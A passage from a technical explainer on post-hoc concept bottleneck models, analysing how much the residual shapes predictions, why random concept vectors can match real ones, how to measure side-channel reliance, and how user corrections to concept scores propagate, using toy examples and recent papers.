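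If all four models for a task use the same AudioCLIP embedding, each PCBM is a linear function of that embedding, so either hybrid could represent it. On ESC-50, the hybrid with text concepts scored 0.280, although it could have represented the PCBM that scored 0.400. On UrbanSound8K, the hybrid with concepts from examples scored 0.462, although it could have represented a PCBM that scored 0.558. The embedding evidently contained useful information that these residuals did not learn to use.

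Too few updates or too strong a penalty could produce this result. ESC-50 has only 2,000 recordings, compared with 50,000 training images in CIFAR, so 10 epochs contain far fewer updates to the residual weights. The penalty also has a stronger effect if the embedding's entries are small, because the residual then needs large weights to change a logit by a useful amount. Training for longer with a weaker penalty would test both explanations.

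The PCBM-h also fell well short of the original model's accuracy in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), which used it as a baseline for a new design. The paper compared it with a black box on five tasks: adding two handwritten digits (MNIST-ADD), naming a shape with its colour and background (SHAPES), identifying birds (CUB) and other animals (AwA2), and working out a recipe from the ingredients in a computer-generated kitchen (PseudoKitchens). All the models used the same frozen CLIP backbone, which was larger than the one in the original experiments.

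| Accuracy | Black box | PCBM | PCBM-h | Share of gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-ADD | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 47% |
| SHAPES | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 54% |
| CUB | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 53% |
| AwA2 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 33% |
| PseudoKitchens | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 71% |

The black box in this comparison has the architecture of a concept embedding model, a bottleneck that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score, but Hill and colleagues trained it without concept labels. For each concept, it computes two vectors from the CLIP embedding and mixes them in proportions that also depend on the embedding. This mixing multiplies one function of the embedding by another, so the black box is nonlinear, unlike a linear probe, and can use the embedding in ways that no PCBM-h with a linear residual can.

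That may account for much of the shortfall, but the training settings could also have contributed. Hill and colleagues used the settings from the PCBM's released code, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues had chosen those for other tasks and backbones. A linear probe on the same embeddings would separate the two causes, but Hill and colleagues do not include one among their baselines. If the probe did as well as the black box, the problem would be how the residual was fitted, and if it did no better than the PCBM-h, the problem would be the restriction to linear functions.

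### Random concepts

Even when a PCBM has no residual and must classify from its concept scores alone, its accuracy doesn't prove that the concepts are meaningful. Schmalwasser and colleagues got competitive accuracy from random vectors. They froze the vectors, trained a classifier on the resulting scores, and repeated the experiment with larger and larger banks.

On CIFAR-100, with the same type of CLIP backbone that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors until it matched that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Banks of real concepts, taken from Broden (a labelled image collection), ConceptNet and the language model GPT-3, did only marginally better than random banks of the same size. Some of the benefit of the larger text banks on CIFAR-100 therefore probably came simply from having 527 vectors instead of 170.

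A small example shows how a classifier can work with meaningless scores. Suppose an embedding has two entries, z₁ for flat top and z₂ for dog, and the original model's logit for "table" is 1.2z₁ + 1.3z₂. Replace the two concept vectors with the arbitrary vectors (2, 1) and (1, −1). Leaving out the division by squared length, which only rescales the scores, they are

s₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − z₂.

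Neither score measures a flat top or a dog, but you can solve the two equations to get z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/3 and z₂ = (s₁ − 2s₂)/3. Substituting these into the original logit gives about 0.83s₁ − 0.47s₂, so a linear classifier with those two weights makes the same predictions as the original model. If the random vectors had been named "wooden" and "striped", someone reading the weights would conclude that wood counts in favour of a table and stripes count against it.

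Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general version for embeddings that lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, where m can be much smaller than the length of the embedding. Every embedding then has the form f(x) = Uz, where the columns of U are m perpendicular directions of length one and z holds m coordinates. If the rows of P are K random vectors, the scores are

s = Pf(x) = (PU)z.

When K is at least m, these equations almost always have a unique solution, z = (PU)⁺s, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. If V is the weight matrix of the original last layer, the concept weights W = VU(PU)⁺ reproduce that layer's output exactly, since Ws = VUz = Vf(x).

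Real embeddings tend to lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the embedding has entries, rather than exactly in a flat subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore rely on a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the theorem that random projections roughly preserve the distances between points. The number of random vectors needed depends mainly on properties of the surface, including its dimension, and much less on the length of the embedding. With that many vectors, the scores still contain enough information to recover the embedding, although this may take a nonlinear classifier.

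The elastic-net penalty of a PCBM discourages this kind of reconstruction, which generally requires a nonzero weight on every score. Accuracy is therefore harder to attribute to reconstruction when a model uses only a few concepts than when it uses hundreds. The eight-concept skin-lesion models are the best example in the original results, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not compare them with eight random vectors.

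Concept scores can also leak information, meaning that they carry information about the class beyond whether the concept is present. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) reports that models with concepts chosen in advance by people or language models are often much less accurate than the black box when the comparison controls for leakage. Some of an ordinary PCBM's accuracy may therefore come from information in its concept scores beyond their stated meaning.

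### Checking the concept scores directly

Schmalwasser and colleagues used their synthetic pictures of coloured and textured shapes to check whether each score measures its concept. The task was to sort pictures of single shapes into 36 classes, such as "red striped square".

They tried two classifiers on each set of concept scores. They trained the first on the scores in the usual way. The second applied the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, so it put a picture that scored as red, striped and square into the class "red striped square". Both should succeed if the scores measure the concepts they are named after. If only the trained classifier succeeds, it must be using the scores in some other way.

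| How the model learned its concepts | Concepts correct on the task's images | Accuracy, trained classifier | Accuracy, correct rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| From images that look different | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| From true labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| From labels generated with CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| From labels generated with Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

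The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy did not indicate which concept scores were wrong. With the correct rule, accuracy ranged from 100% down to 4%, barely better than the 3% expected from guessing.

The second row matches the situation of a PCBM that takes its concept images from another dataset. Schmalwasser and colleagues blame covariate shift, in which the concept keeps its definition but the images that show it look different. A vector that separates striped from plain fabrics may be relying on some property of fabric that doesn't carry over to drawings of squares.

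You can estimate the size of this shift without concept labels for the task by training a classifier to tell the embeddings of the borrowed images from those of the task's images. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the two collections is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. When Schmalwasser and colleagues moved concept vectors between the synthetic collections, the vectors' errors had a correlation above 0.9 with this distance.

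The last three rows concern models that learn concepts from imperfect labels on the task's own images. Several successors to the PCBM do this, using another AI model to generate the labels. Here the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. Let δ(x) be the generated label for an image minus its true label. After training on the generated labels, the concept predictor is still the best one for the true labels if

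average of δ(x) · f(x) = 0,

which requires the errors to be uncorrelated with every entry of the embedding. Random errors meet this condition and cancel out over many images, which is why flipping a quarter of the labels did so little harm. But if a labelling model marks "boat" whenever it sees water, its errors line up with whatever part of the embedding represents water, and the concept predictor learns to detect water.

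Grounding DINO, an object detector trained on natural photographs, often failed to recognise concepts in these simple drawings. The resulting concept predictions were still right 85% of the time. Each picture has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent, and a predictor that nearly always predicts "absent" will usually be right. Such predictions do little to distinguish the classes, so the correct rule fails.

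Faulty concept scores also occur with real photographs. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) examined PCBMs trained on the CUB bird dataset, where human annotators had recorded which attributes each picture shows and where they are. For each picture, they multiplied every concept score by its weight for the predicted species to find the concepts that contributed most. In many cases, these concepts were absent from the picture.

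When a picture contained an important concept, Aysel and colleagues made a heatmap of the parts that contributed to the concept's score. The heatmap often covered the whole bird or highlighted the wrong part. Midavaine and colleagues also found heatmaps that covered an entire object when the concept was only one part of it. One cause, according to Aysel and colleagues, is that concepts naturally occur together. If most birds with black wings also have black tails, the example pictures for "black wings" will mostly show both, and the concept vector can respond to either.

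A PCBM-h uses the same concept scores as the PCBM it started from, so those scores have the same faults. Its accuracy is even less useful for detecting them, because the residual can correct prediction errors that faulty scores would otherwise cause.

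## How much of each prediction comes from the residual?

Adding the residual changes the predicted class of at least 16% of CIFAR-100 test images, and possibly many more. This percentage excludes images where the residual changed the logits but not the predicted class. You can also measure how much the residual changes the model's confidence, what share of the logit it supplies, and how much it alters each concept's weight. These measures can differ greatly for the same prediction.

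### Agreement

Agreement is the share of inputs on which the model predicts the same class with and without its residual. It is easy to compute for a PCBM-h because removing the residual leaves the original PCBM, which can classify by itself.

The toy table detector gives the same answer with and without its residual on both A and B, so we need another photograph to show a disagreement. Input C, a side view of a wooden table with no dog, has the embedding (0.1, −0.5, 0.8). The flat top is barely visible, but the wood grain is strong. The concept branch contributes 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, and the residual predictor contributes 0.02 − 0.25 + 0.72 = 0.49.

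| Input | Concept branch | Residual | Logit | Probability of a table, concept branch alone | Probability of a table, full model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.80 | 1.15 | 2.95 | 86% | 95% |
| B | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.85 | 38% | 30% |
| C | −0.30 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 43% | 55% |

The residual changes the answer only for C, so agreement is two out of three. Photograph A counts as unchanged, even though the residual supplied 1.15 of its logit. The residual would have had to contribute less than −1.8 to change A's answer.

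In an extreme case, the residual could copy the concept branch exactly, since a linear function of the embedding can reproduce the concept logits. This would double every logit without changing any predicted class. Agreement would be 100%, even though half of every logit came from the residual.

### Limits from published accuracies

You can work out limits on agreement from the accuracies of a PCBM and its PCBM-h, without running either model. When the residual changes a prediction, it can fix a mistake, break a correct answer, or swap one wrong class for another. As shares of all test images,

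accuracy gain = fixed − broken,

changed predictions = fixed + broken + swapped.

The share of changed predictions is therefore at least as large as the accuracy gain. It is at most the sum of the two models' error rates, because a prediction can't change on an image that both models classify correctly.

On CIFAR-100 with the 170 labelled concepts, accuracy rose from 0.520 to 0.680, so the residual changed at least 16% of the predictions. The error rates were 48% and 32%, so it changed at most 80%. The same calculation for the other accuracies that Yuksekgonul and colleagues published gives these limits:

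| Dataset and concept bank | Minimum share changed | Maximum share changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 170 concepts from labelled images | 9.4% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 206 concepts from text | 4.1% | 29.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 170 concepts from labelled images | 16.0% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 527 concepts from text | 9.1% | 70.9% |
| CUB, 112 concepts | 2.2% | 80.2% |

Only the CIFAR-10 limits are narrow enough to be informative. They put agreement between 65% and 91% with labelled concepts. The CUB limits are consistent with a residual that changes hardly any predictions or one that changes most of them.

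You can also use the minimum to work out how many of the hybrid's correct answers depend on the residual. On CIFAR-100, the hybrid classifies 68% of the images correctly, and the concept branch alone gets at least 24% of those images wrong (16 of every 68). In the experiments by Hill and colleagues, the residual raised accuracy at adding handwritten digits from 0.16 to 0.53, so without it, at least 70% of the hybrid's correct answers would have been wrong.

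When accuracy doesn't rise, the minimum is zero and therefore uninformative. Midavaine and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.280 on ESC-50 both with and without the residual. The residual could have changed no predictions, or it could have corrected as many as it made wrong.

This reasoning doesn't work for the skin-lesion results, because AUROC depends on how a model ranks images, not on which class it predicts. A residual that added 5 to every lesion's malignancy logit could turn most "benign" predictions into "malignant" but would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. The AUROC can also rise without any predicted class changing, if the residual only reorders lesions that stay on the same side of the decision threshold. On HAM10000, the gain of 0.015 means the hybrid ranks another 1.5% of malignant-benign pairs correctly, but we can't infer a minimum number of changed predictions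 from it. The same problem applies to COCO-Stuff, because mean average precision also depends on rankings.

### Change in confidence

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. Comparing confidence with and without the residual shows some of the influence that agreement doesn't measure. The residual raises the model's confidence that A shows a table from 86% to 95%, and its confidence that B doesn't show one from 62% to 70%.

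The measure works badly for C. The concept branch is 57% confident that C doesn't show a table, and the full model is 55% confident that it does. The two confidences differ by less than 3 percentage points, even though the predictions are opposite. Tracking the probability of one fixed class avoids this problem. The probability of a table rises by 12 points, from 43% to 55%.

How much a residual contribution changes confidence also depends on the logit it is added to. A contribution of 1.15 raises a probability of 50% to 76%, but it raises a probability of 99% only to 99.7%. The first increase is almost 40 times as large as the second.

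### The evidence from CIFAR

Yuksekgonul and colleagues grouped the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images by the PCBM's confidence, using the models with 170 labelled concepts. For each group, they measured how often the PCBM was right and how often the PCBM-h predicted the same class as the PCBM. Both were high when the PCBM was confident. The residual changed predictions mostly when the PCBM's confidence was low and it was likely to be wrong. The residual also changed confidence less, on average, when the PCBM was more confident.

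They count mistakes, changed predictions and fixes, and conclude that the residual changes a prediction only when it fixes a mistake. Taken literally, this would mean the residual never breaks a correct answer or swaps one wrong class for another. On CIFAR-100, it would then change 16% of the predictions, rather than at least 16%. The hybrid still misclassifies 32% of the images, and the PCBM would have to give the same wrong answer on every one of them, which would be surprising with 100 classes.

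A weaker reading is that the residual changes a prediction only when the PCBM was wrong, whether or not the new answer is right. In that case, it would have changed between 16% and 48% of predictions on CIFAR-100, and between 9.4% and 22.3% on CIFAR-10. Elsewhere they write only that the residual "mostly" changes likely mistakes, which fits the accuracies more easily.

The link with confidence is real, but it is weak evidence that the residual contributes less when the concepts are sufficient. With two classes, changing an answer that the concept branch gives with 60% confidence requires a logit shift of 0.4, compared with 4.6 at 99% confidence. Even a residual whose contribution was equally large for every image would therefore change mostly low-confidence predictions, and it would affect confidence less when the concept branch was already confident.

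The residual predictor takes only the embedding as input, so it cannot directly shrink its output when the concept branch is confident. Its output will be smaller on those images only if their embeddings happen to make it so. Plotting the residual's contribution to the logits, rather than its effect on confidence, against the concept branch's confidence would show whether this happens.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that the residual may dominate when the bottleneck is insufficient. CIFAR-100 is a likely case, because they attribute the PCBM's low accuracy there to a concept bank that can't distinguish the finer classes.

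### Share of the logit

A PCBM-h adds its two parts together, so you can calculate what fraction of the sum comes from the residual. The fraction is 1.15 / 2.95 = 39% for input A and −0.35 / −0.85 = 41% for B, although both photographs counted as unaffected under the agreement measure.

With more than two classes, the residual's share should be measured on the margin, which is the difference between the logits of two classes, usually the predicted class and the runner-up. A single logit is unsuitable because adding 10 to the residual's output for every class would make its share of each logit much larger without changing any probability, whereas the 10s cancel in the margin. The share still depends on which classes you compare, since the residual may help separate "rose" from "tulip" but contribute little to separating "rose" from "bus".

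The share becomes misleading when the two contributions have opposite signs. For C, the residual's share is 0.49 / 0.19 = 258% and the concept branch's is −158%. These add up to 100%, but neither can be read as a fraction of the logit. If the residual's contribution were 0.31, the logit would be 0.01 and the residual's share would be 3,100%. One fix is to divide the absolute value of the residual's contribution by the sum of both absolute values, which gives 0.49 / (0.30 + 0.49) = 62% for C and leaves the shares for A and B unchanged.

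Cancellation inside the residual is harder to deal with. For a photograph with the embedding (0, −0.9, 0.5), the residual's dog term is −0.45 and its wood-grain term is 0.45. These cancel, so the residual's share is zero even though the residual used two features of the photograph.

The residual's share also depends on the baseline from which contributions are measured. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) splits a logit into its value for the average training image and the amount each concept adds or subtracts by being more or less likely than usual. If the toy model's average training photograph has the embedding (0.2, 0.2, 0.5), the concept branch contributes 0.36 to that photograph's logit and the residual contributes 0.59. The wood grain in A is exactly average, so it adds nothing relative to this baseline. A gains 1.44 from the concept branch and 0.56 from the residual, which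 makes the residual's share 28% instead of 39%.

Both figures are correct. The 39% is a share of the whole logit, and the 28% is a share of what makes A different from a typical photograph. Readers need to know the baseline to interpret a reported share.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose logits are also split this way, into an exact sum of concept contributions and a residual. It warns of "residual domination", where the residual contributes most of the prediction and the split becomes "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". To check for this, it proposes measuring how much of each prediction comes from the concepts.

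### Effective concept weights

The residual adds some information that the concept bank lacks, and it also changes how much the existing concepts count. You can separate these two effects by splitting the residual's weights into a part inside the concept span and a part outside it.

For one class, let w be the concept weights and wᵣ the residual weights. As before, Q is the matrix whose row i is cᵢ/‖cᵢ‖², so the concept scores are s(x) = Qf(x). Any wᵣ can be written as

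wᵣ = Qᵀa + u,

where Qᵀa lies in the concept span and u is perpendicular to every concept vector. The logit is then

(w + a) · s(x) + u · f(x) + constants.

The entries of a act as extra concept weights, so the effective concept weights are w + a. Only u · f(x) comes from directions outside the concept span. If the concept vectors are linearly independent, a is unique and equals (QQᵀ)⁻¹Qwᵣ.

In the toy model, the residual weights are (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). The part inside the concept span is (0.2, 0.5, 0), and the part outside it is (0, 0, 0.9).

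| | Flat top | Dog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displayed concept weight | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Added by the residual | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Effective concept weight | 1.2 | 1.3 |

In the full model, a dog is stronger evidence for a table than a flat top is, although the displayed weights rank a flat top highest.

For input A, the residual's 1.15 consists of 0.70 from re-weighting the two concepts and 0.45 from wood grain. Only the wood grain term, 15% of the total logit, comes from outside the concept span. You could move the 0.70 into the concept branch by displaying the weights (1.2, 1.3) and keeping only wood grain in the residual. Every prediction would stay the same, but the residual's share of A's logit would fall from 39% to 15%. The logit share depends partly on how training happened to divide the weights between the branches.

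Moving the weights makes the display more accurate but harder to read. The residual's weights aren't sparse, so after the move nearly every concept would usually have a nonzero weight for every class.

The effective weights also become unstable when concept vectors overlap. Suppose the vector for brown hair is (1, 0) and the vector for black hair is (0.98, 0.2), both with a length of about 1. A small residual weight vector of (0, 0.2) has the same effect as adding about 1 to the weight on black hair and subtracting 0.98 from the weight on brown hair. These two large changes almost cancel on most images, but they would look like a major correction in a list of weights.

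The larger the concept bank, the more the residual's weights will tend to lie inside its span by chance. If you chose the weights at random, the expected share of their squared length inside the span would be the number of independent concept vectors divided by the number of dimensions in the embedding. For the 1,024-dimensional CLIP embedding, this is 17% with 170 concepts, 51% with 527 and 80% with 822. With 1,024 independent concepts, the span would cover the whole embedding space, and every possible residual would count as re-weighting. The length of the weights also doesn't measure their effect, because a large weight on a direction in which the embeddings hardly vary does little to tell images apart.

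The geometry also doesn't determine what the residual detects. Wood grain is outside the toy model's concept span, but if most flat tops are wooden, wood grain still carries information about flat tops. A poorly learned concept vector causes a similar problem. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between PCBM concept vectors and the true concept directions in their synthetic images. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.96 for vectors learned from the task's own images and 0.47 for vectors learned from images that looked different.

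A similarity of 0.47 corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees. If the vector for "dog" is that far from the true dog direction, much of the true direction can lie outside the concept span. The residual could then respond to dogs through u, and the effective weight on "dog" would not include that response.

### Measures based on performance

Another approach is to compare how well the model performs with and without each part. For PIE, the model that combines readable curves with decision trees, Wang and colleagues defined the π-score as

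π-score = R²(readable part alone) / R²(whole model),

where R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. A score near 1 means that the readable part alone explains almost as much as the whole model.

The closest equivalent for a classifier is the PCBM's accuracy divided by the PCBM-h's, which is 76% for CIFAR-100, 89% for CIFAR-10 and 96% for CUB. These ratios measure how well the concept branch does alone, but not how much the residual contributes. If the residual copied the concept branch's output, it would supply half of every logit, yet the ratio would be 100%.

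*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes Concept Channel Importance for bottlenecks with a side channel. It measures the concepts' share of the total reduction in the model's loss. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain between players, split this reduction between the concepts and the side channel. Each gets the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second.

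For example, suppose that the concepts alone reduce the loss by 0.5, the side channel alone reduces it by 0.4, and both together reduce it by 0.6. Each component's score is the average of its reduction alone and its reduction when added to the other. The concepts score (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35 and the side channel scores (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25, so the importance of the concepts is 0.35 / 0.60 = 58%. The side channel adds only 0.1 once the concepts are available because most of its information overlaps with theirs, but its score is higher because the average also counts the 0.4 it achieves alone.

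Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping the concepts' Shapley importance above 50%. They also measured how far accuracy fell when they shuffled the values of either the concepts or the side channel among the test images. In a model that sorted clothing into ten classes using eight incomplete concepts, the concepts' importance was 80%. Shuffling the concepts cut accuracy by 59 percentage points, but shuffling the side channel still cut it by 35. Across their datasets, the side channel had to be limited more strongly for the concepts to matter more than the side channel on the shuffling test than on the Shapley measure.

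In Kalampalikis and colleagues' clothing model, the side channel made up for what the concepts missed, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues hoped the residual would in a PCBM-h. Its output was nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which the concepts can identify, and varied a lot for T-shirts and shirts, which have the same concepts. But Kalampalikis and colleagues randomly switched off the side channel during training to encourage the model to use its concepts, and a PCBM-h's residual isn't trained this way.

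### Replacing the residual with its average

In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) proposed a version of agreement for any concept model with a side channel. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the model predicts the same class in its default mode, which uses the side channel normally, and in a bottleneck mode, which replaces the side channel's value with one that doesn't depend on the input. In bottleneck mode, only the concepts can distinguish one image from another. A high score means that the side channel rarely changes the predicted class.

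They describe many existing designs, including the PCBM-h, within one framework. They treat the residual's output as the side channel, which the model adds to the concept branch's score. They call the PCBM-h "functionally interpretable" because a person can follow how it combines its inputs. However, one of those inputs has no human meaning, so the prediction as a whole is only partly interpretable.

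To find the replacement value, Debot and Marra start from the distribution of side-channel values over the training data. Using the whole distribution takes a lot of computation when the side channel is a long vector, so in practice they use the average vector. For a PCBM-h, the equivalent is to replace the residual's output with its average over the training images. This average is 0.59 in the toy model and, because the residual is linear, equals the residual's output for the average embedding.

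| Input | Full model | Residual deleted | Residual replaced by its average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.95, table | 1.80, table | 2.39, table |
| B | −0.85, no table | −0.50, no table | 0.09, table |
| C | 0.19, table | −0.30, no table | 0.29, table |

Both methods give an agreement of two out of three, but the photograph that depends on the residual is different in each. Deleting the residual changes the prediction for C, while replacing it with its average changes the prediction for B.

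This happens because deleting the residual restores the original PCBM's predictions, while replacing it with its average removes only its image-specific information. If the residual had the same output for every image, deleting it could change many predictions, but replacing it with its average would change none.

Deleting the residual is a suitable test for a PCBM-h because its concept branch was trained to classify on its own. For a model whose concept branch and side channel were trained together, replacing the side channel's values is a fairer test than setting them to zero, which could produce an input that never occurred in training.

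The score is an estimate from a sample of inputs, so Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate its uncertainty. For n independent inputs, the probability that the estimate is wrong by at least ε is no more than 2e^(−2nε²). They give the example of a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. This interval is too narrow. Setting the bound to 5% gives

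ε = √(ln 40 / 2n) = √(3.69 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043,

so the interval is about 55.7% to 64.3%. For a margin of 2 points, the inequality requires about 4,600 inputs. With the 10,000 test images in CIFAR the margin is 1.4 points, and with the 500 in the ISIC test set it is 6.1.

### Heavy use where the concepts suffice

Debot and Marra tested five models related to the PCBM-h, but not the PCBM-h itself. The closest was their Linear Residual Model, which applies a linear layer to the concepts and a side-channel vector. Unlike in a PCBM-h, a neural network with hidden layers produces the side channel, the concepts are strictly yes or no, and the weights on the concepts and the side channel are trained at the same time.

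The experiments used two datasets. In CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the models predicted whether a person was male, young or attractive from other facial attributes, which don't contain enough information for the task. In MNIST-Addition, the models added two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits' identities, which determine the sum exactly.

The models trained only for accuracy had low scores on both datasets. In the most accurate Linear Residual Model on CelebA, many of the largest weights for "young" were on unnamed side-channel entries. On MNIST-Addition, even models that could have computed the sum from the digits alone relied heavily on the side channel. When Debot and Marra penalized this reliance during training, those models kept their high accuracy without the side channel, so it had been unnecessary.

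Heavy use of a side channel doesn't prove that the concepts are incomplete, because training only for accuracy doesn't favor the concepts when both routes lead to the right answer. This applies less directly to a PCBM-h, where the concept branch learns first and the residual learns mainly from the errors that the concept branch leaves.

Models with a linear concept part had a different problem on MNIST-Addition. They were either accurate and entirely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and inaccurate. Debot and Marra explain this with the XOR function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. For example, suppose a model must decide whether a photograph shows a single shoe, and its concepts are "left shoe" and "right shoe", each 0 or 1. The concepts determine the answer, but a linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b would need

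b < 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be positive. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

A side channel can solve the problem by supplying two new features, "left but not right" and "right but not left". A linear layer then only has to detect whether either is present. The side channel combines the concepts in a way that the linear layer can't, but it adds no information about the photograph beyond what the concepts already contain.

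The same can happen in a PCBM-h. If all four combinations of shoes are equally common, neither concept is useful alone, and the concept branch gives both a weight of zero. If the backbone already represents "single shoe" as a direction in its embedding, the residual can use that direction to supply 100% of the logit, even though the concept set is complete.

The result for addition depends on how the models produce their answers, however. The linear model that Debot and Marra tested makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each possible sum. Every sum from 1 to 17 can come from more than one pair of digits, so those decisions run into the XOR problem. A PCBM with a softmax picks the class with the highest logit instead. If the two digits are d₁ and d₂, it can give each possible sum t the logit

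2t(d₁ + d₂) − t²,

which is linear in the digits and highest when t = d₁ + d₂. With accurate concept scores for the digits, a linear concept branch could therefore add them without any residual. It still couldn't recognise a single shoe, because with only two classes the softmax depends on one linear margin.

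## What happens when a user corrects a concept on a single input?

Correcting a concept score shifts the logits of a PCBM-h by exactly as much as it shifts those of the PCBM inside it, because the residual predictor doesn't take the scores as input. The correction fixes only part of the mistake if the residual predictor has the same mistake, and it can make the prediction worse if the residual predictor's output was already offsetting the mistake.

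### How far a correction moves the prediction

When a user changes the score of concept i from sᵢ to sᵢ′, the logit of class k changes by

wₖᵢ(sᵢ′ − sᵢ).

Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, give an equivalent expression for models whose last step is linear in the concepts.

Suppose the toy table detector receives input D, a photograph of a table under a crumpled cloth, with the embedding (0.2, −0.5, 0.3). A user sees that the flat-top score of 0.2 is too low and raises it to 1.0, which adds 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8 to the logit.

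| Input D | Concept branch | Residual | Logit | Probability of a table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the correction | −0.20 | 0.06 | −0.14 | 47% |
| After the correction | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 66% |
| If the embedding itself had a flat top of 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 69% |

In the last row, the logit is 0.96 higher than before the correction because the effective weight of "flat top" in the whole model is 1.2. The correction raises the logit by 0.16 less than this because the residual still uses the old value of 0.2 for "flat top".

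Correcting a concept score does not change the residual's output, which can decide the prediction. Input B, the table without a dog, has a dog score of −1, and both branches lower the table logit because the dog is missing. A user who thinks dogs are irrelevant might set the score to 0, which adds 0.8 to the logit of either model. The PCBM's logit rises from −0.5 to 0.3, so it now classifies the input correctly. The hybrid's logit rises from −0.85 to −0.05, so it still misclassifies the input, because the residual still subtracts 0.5 for the missing dog.

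Correcting one concept doesn't change the other concept scores either. Marcou and colleagues point out that the bird dataset has separate attributes for breast colour and underparts colour. Someone who corrects one may have to correct the other by hand.

You could change the embedding instead, so that both branches receive the correction. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues do this for ordinary networks in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). They train a probe to predict concepts from the embedding, then search for a nearby embedding from which the probe predicts the corrected values. Because a PCBM's concept scores are linear in the embedding, the smallest change that corrects one concept is adding (sᵢ′ − sᵢ)cᵢ to the embedding. For input D, this gives the full 0.96.

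Editing the embedding to correct concept i also changes the score of every other concept whose vector is not orthogonal to cᵢ, the vector for concept i. A PCBM-h with two linear branches is equivalent to a linear probe, so making the same edit to the embedding of a probe with no concept branch would give the same prediction.

### Choosing the corrected value

A dermatologist who knows that a lesion has no blue whitish veil still doesn't know what score to enter, because PCBM scores are projections, not probabilities, and have no fixed values for "absent" and "present". Zero has no special meaning either, because the boundary of the SVM used to find a concept vector can fall anywhere along that vector, and the score formula leaves out the boundary's position.

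Koh and colleagues had a similar problem with their bird models, which passed unbounded concept logits to the species classifier. To correct a concept, they set its logit to its 95th percentile over the training images if the concept was present, and to its 5th percentile if absent. They call this rule ad hoc and suspect it partly explains why corrections helped these models less than they helped a model whose classifier was trained on true concept labels. Corrections worked better when they passed probabilities to the classifier instead, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

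The percentile rule can also change a score that was already right. Suppose the flat-top scores in the toy model have a 95th percentile of 0.9. A user who confirms that a photograph with a score of 0.6 shows a flat top would add 0.3 to its logit, while confirming a flat top with a score of 1.1 would subtract 0.2.

For misclassified images, *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) repeatedly subtracts a fixed amount from the scores of selected concepts that contribute to the error, which avoids having to choose a true value for each concept. It then measures how quickly the model loses confidence in the wrong class. This shows how sensitive the prediction is to a concept, but not how the model would respond to a user who knows only whether the concept is present.

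In their version of the PCBM, Laguna and colleagues replaced the projection with a trained probe whose outputs pass through a sigmoid. Each score therefore lies between 0 and 1, and a correction sets it to the true label.

Even with scores on this scale, substituting the true value may distort the concept branch's output, because the branch learned its weights from predicted scores. If a concept's score is typically 0.4 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, the concept needs a weight of 2.5 to contribute 1 to the logit when present. Replacing 0.4 with the true value of 1 then raises the contribution to 2.5. The percentile rule limits this problem by keeping the replacement value within the range of training scores.

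Koh and colleagues' x-ray results fit this explanation. Without corrections, the model whose second step had learned from true concept values was slightly less accurate than the others, but it was more accurate once the researchers had corrected all ten concepts.

### A direct test of the hybrid

Yuksekgonul and colleagues distinguish corrections to single inputs from edits to the whole model, but they tested only the edits. Laguna and colleagues later tested corrections on a PCBM-h. They replaced randomly chosen sets of concept scores with the true values and plotted AUROC against the number of concepts corrected. They also plotted the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure closely related to average precision. They repeated this with ten random seeds on four datasets:

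| Dataset | Task | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | Predict a yes-or-no label that depends on 120 concepts | 30 of the 120 |
| AwA2 | Identify 50 kinds of animal | 85 attributes |
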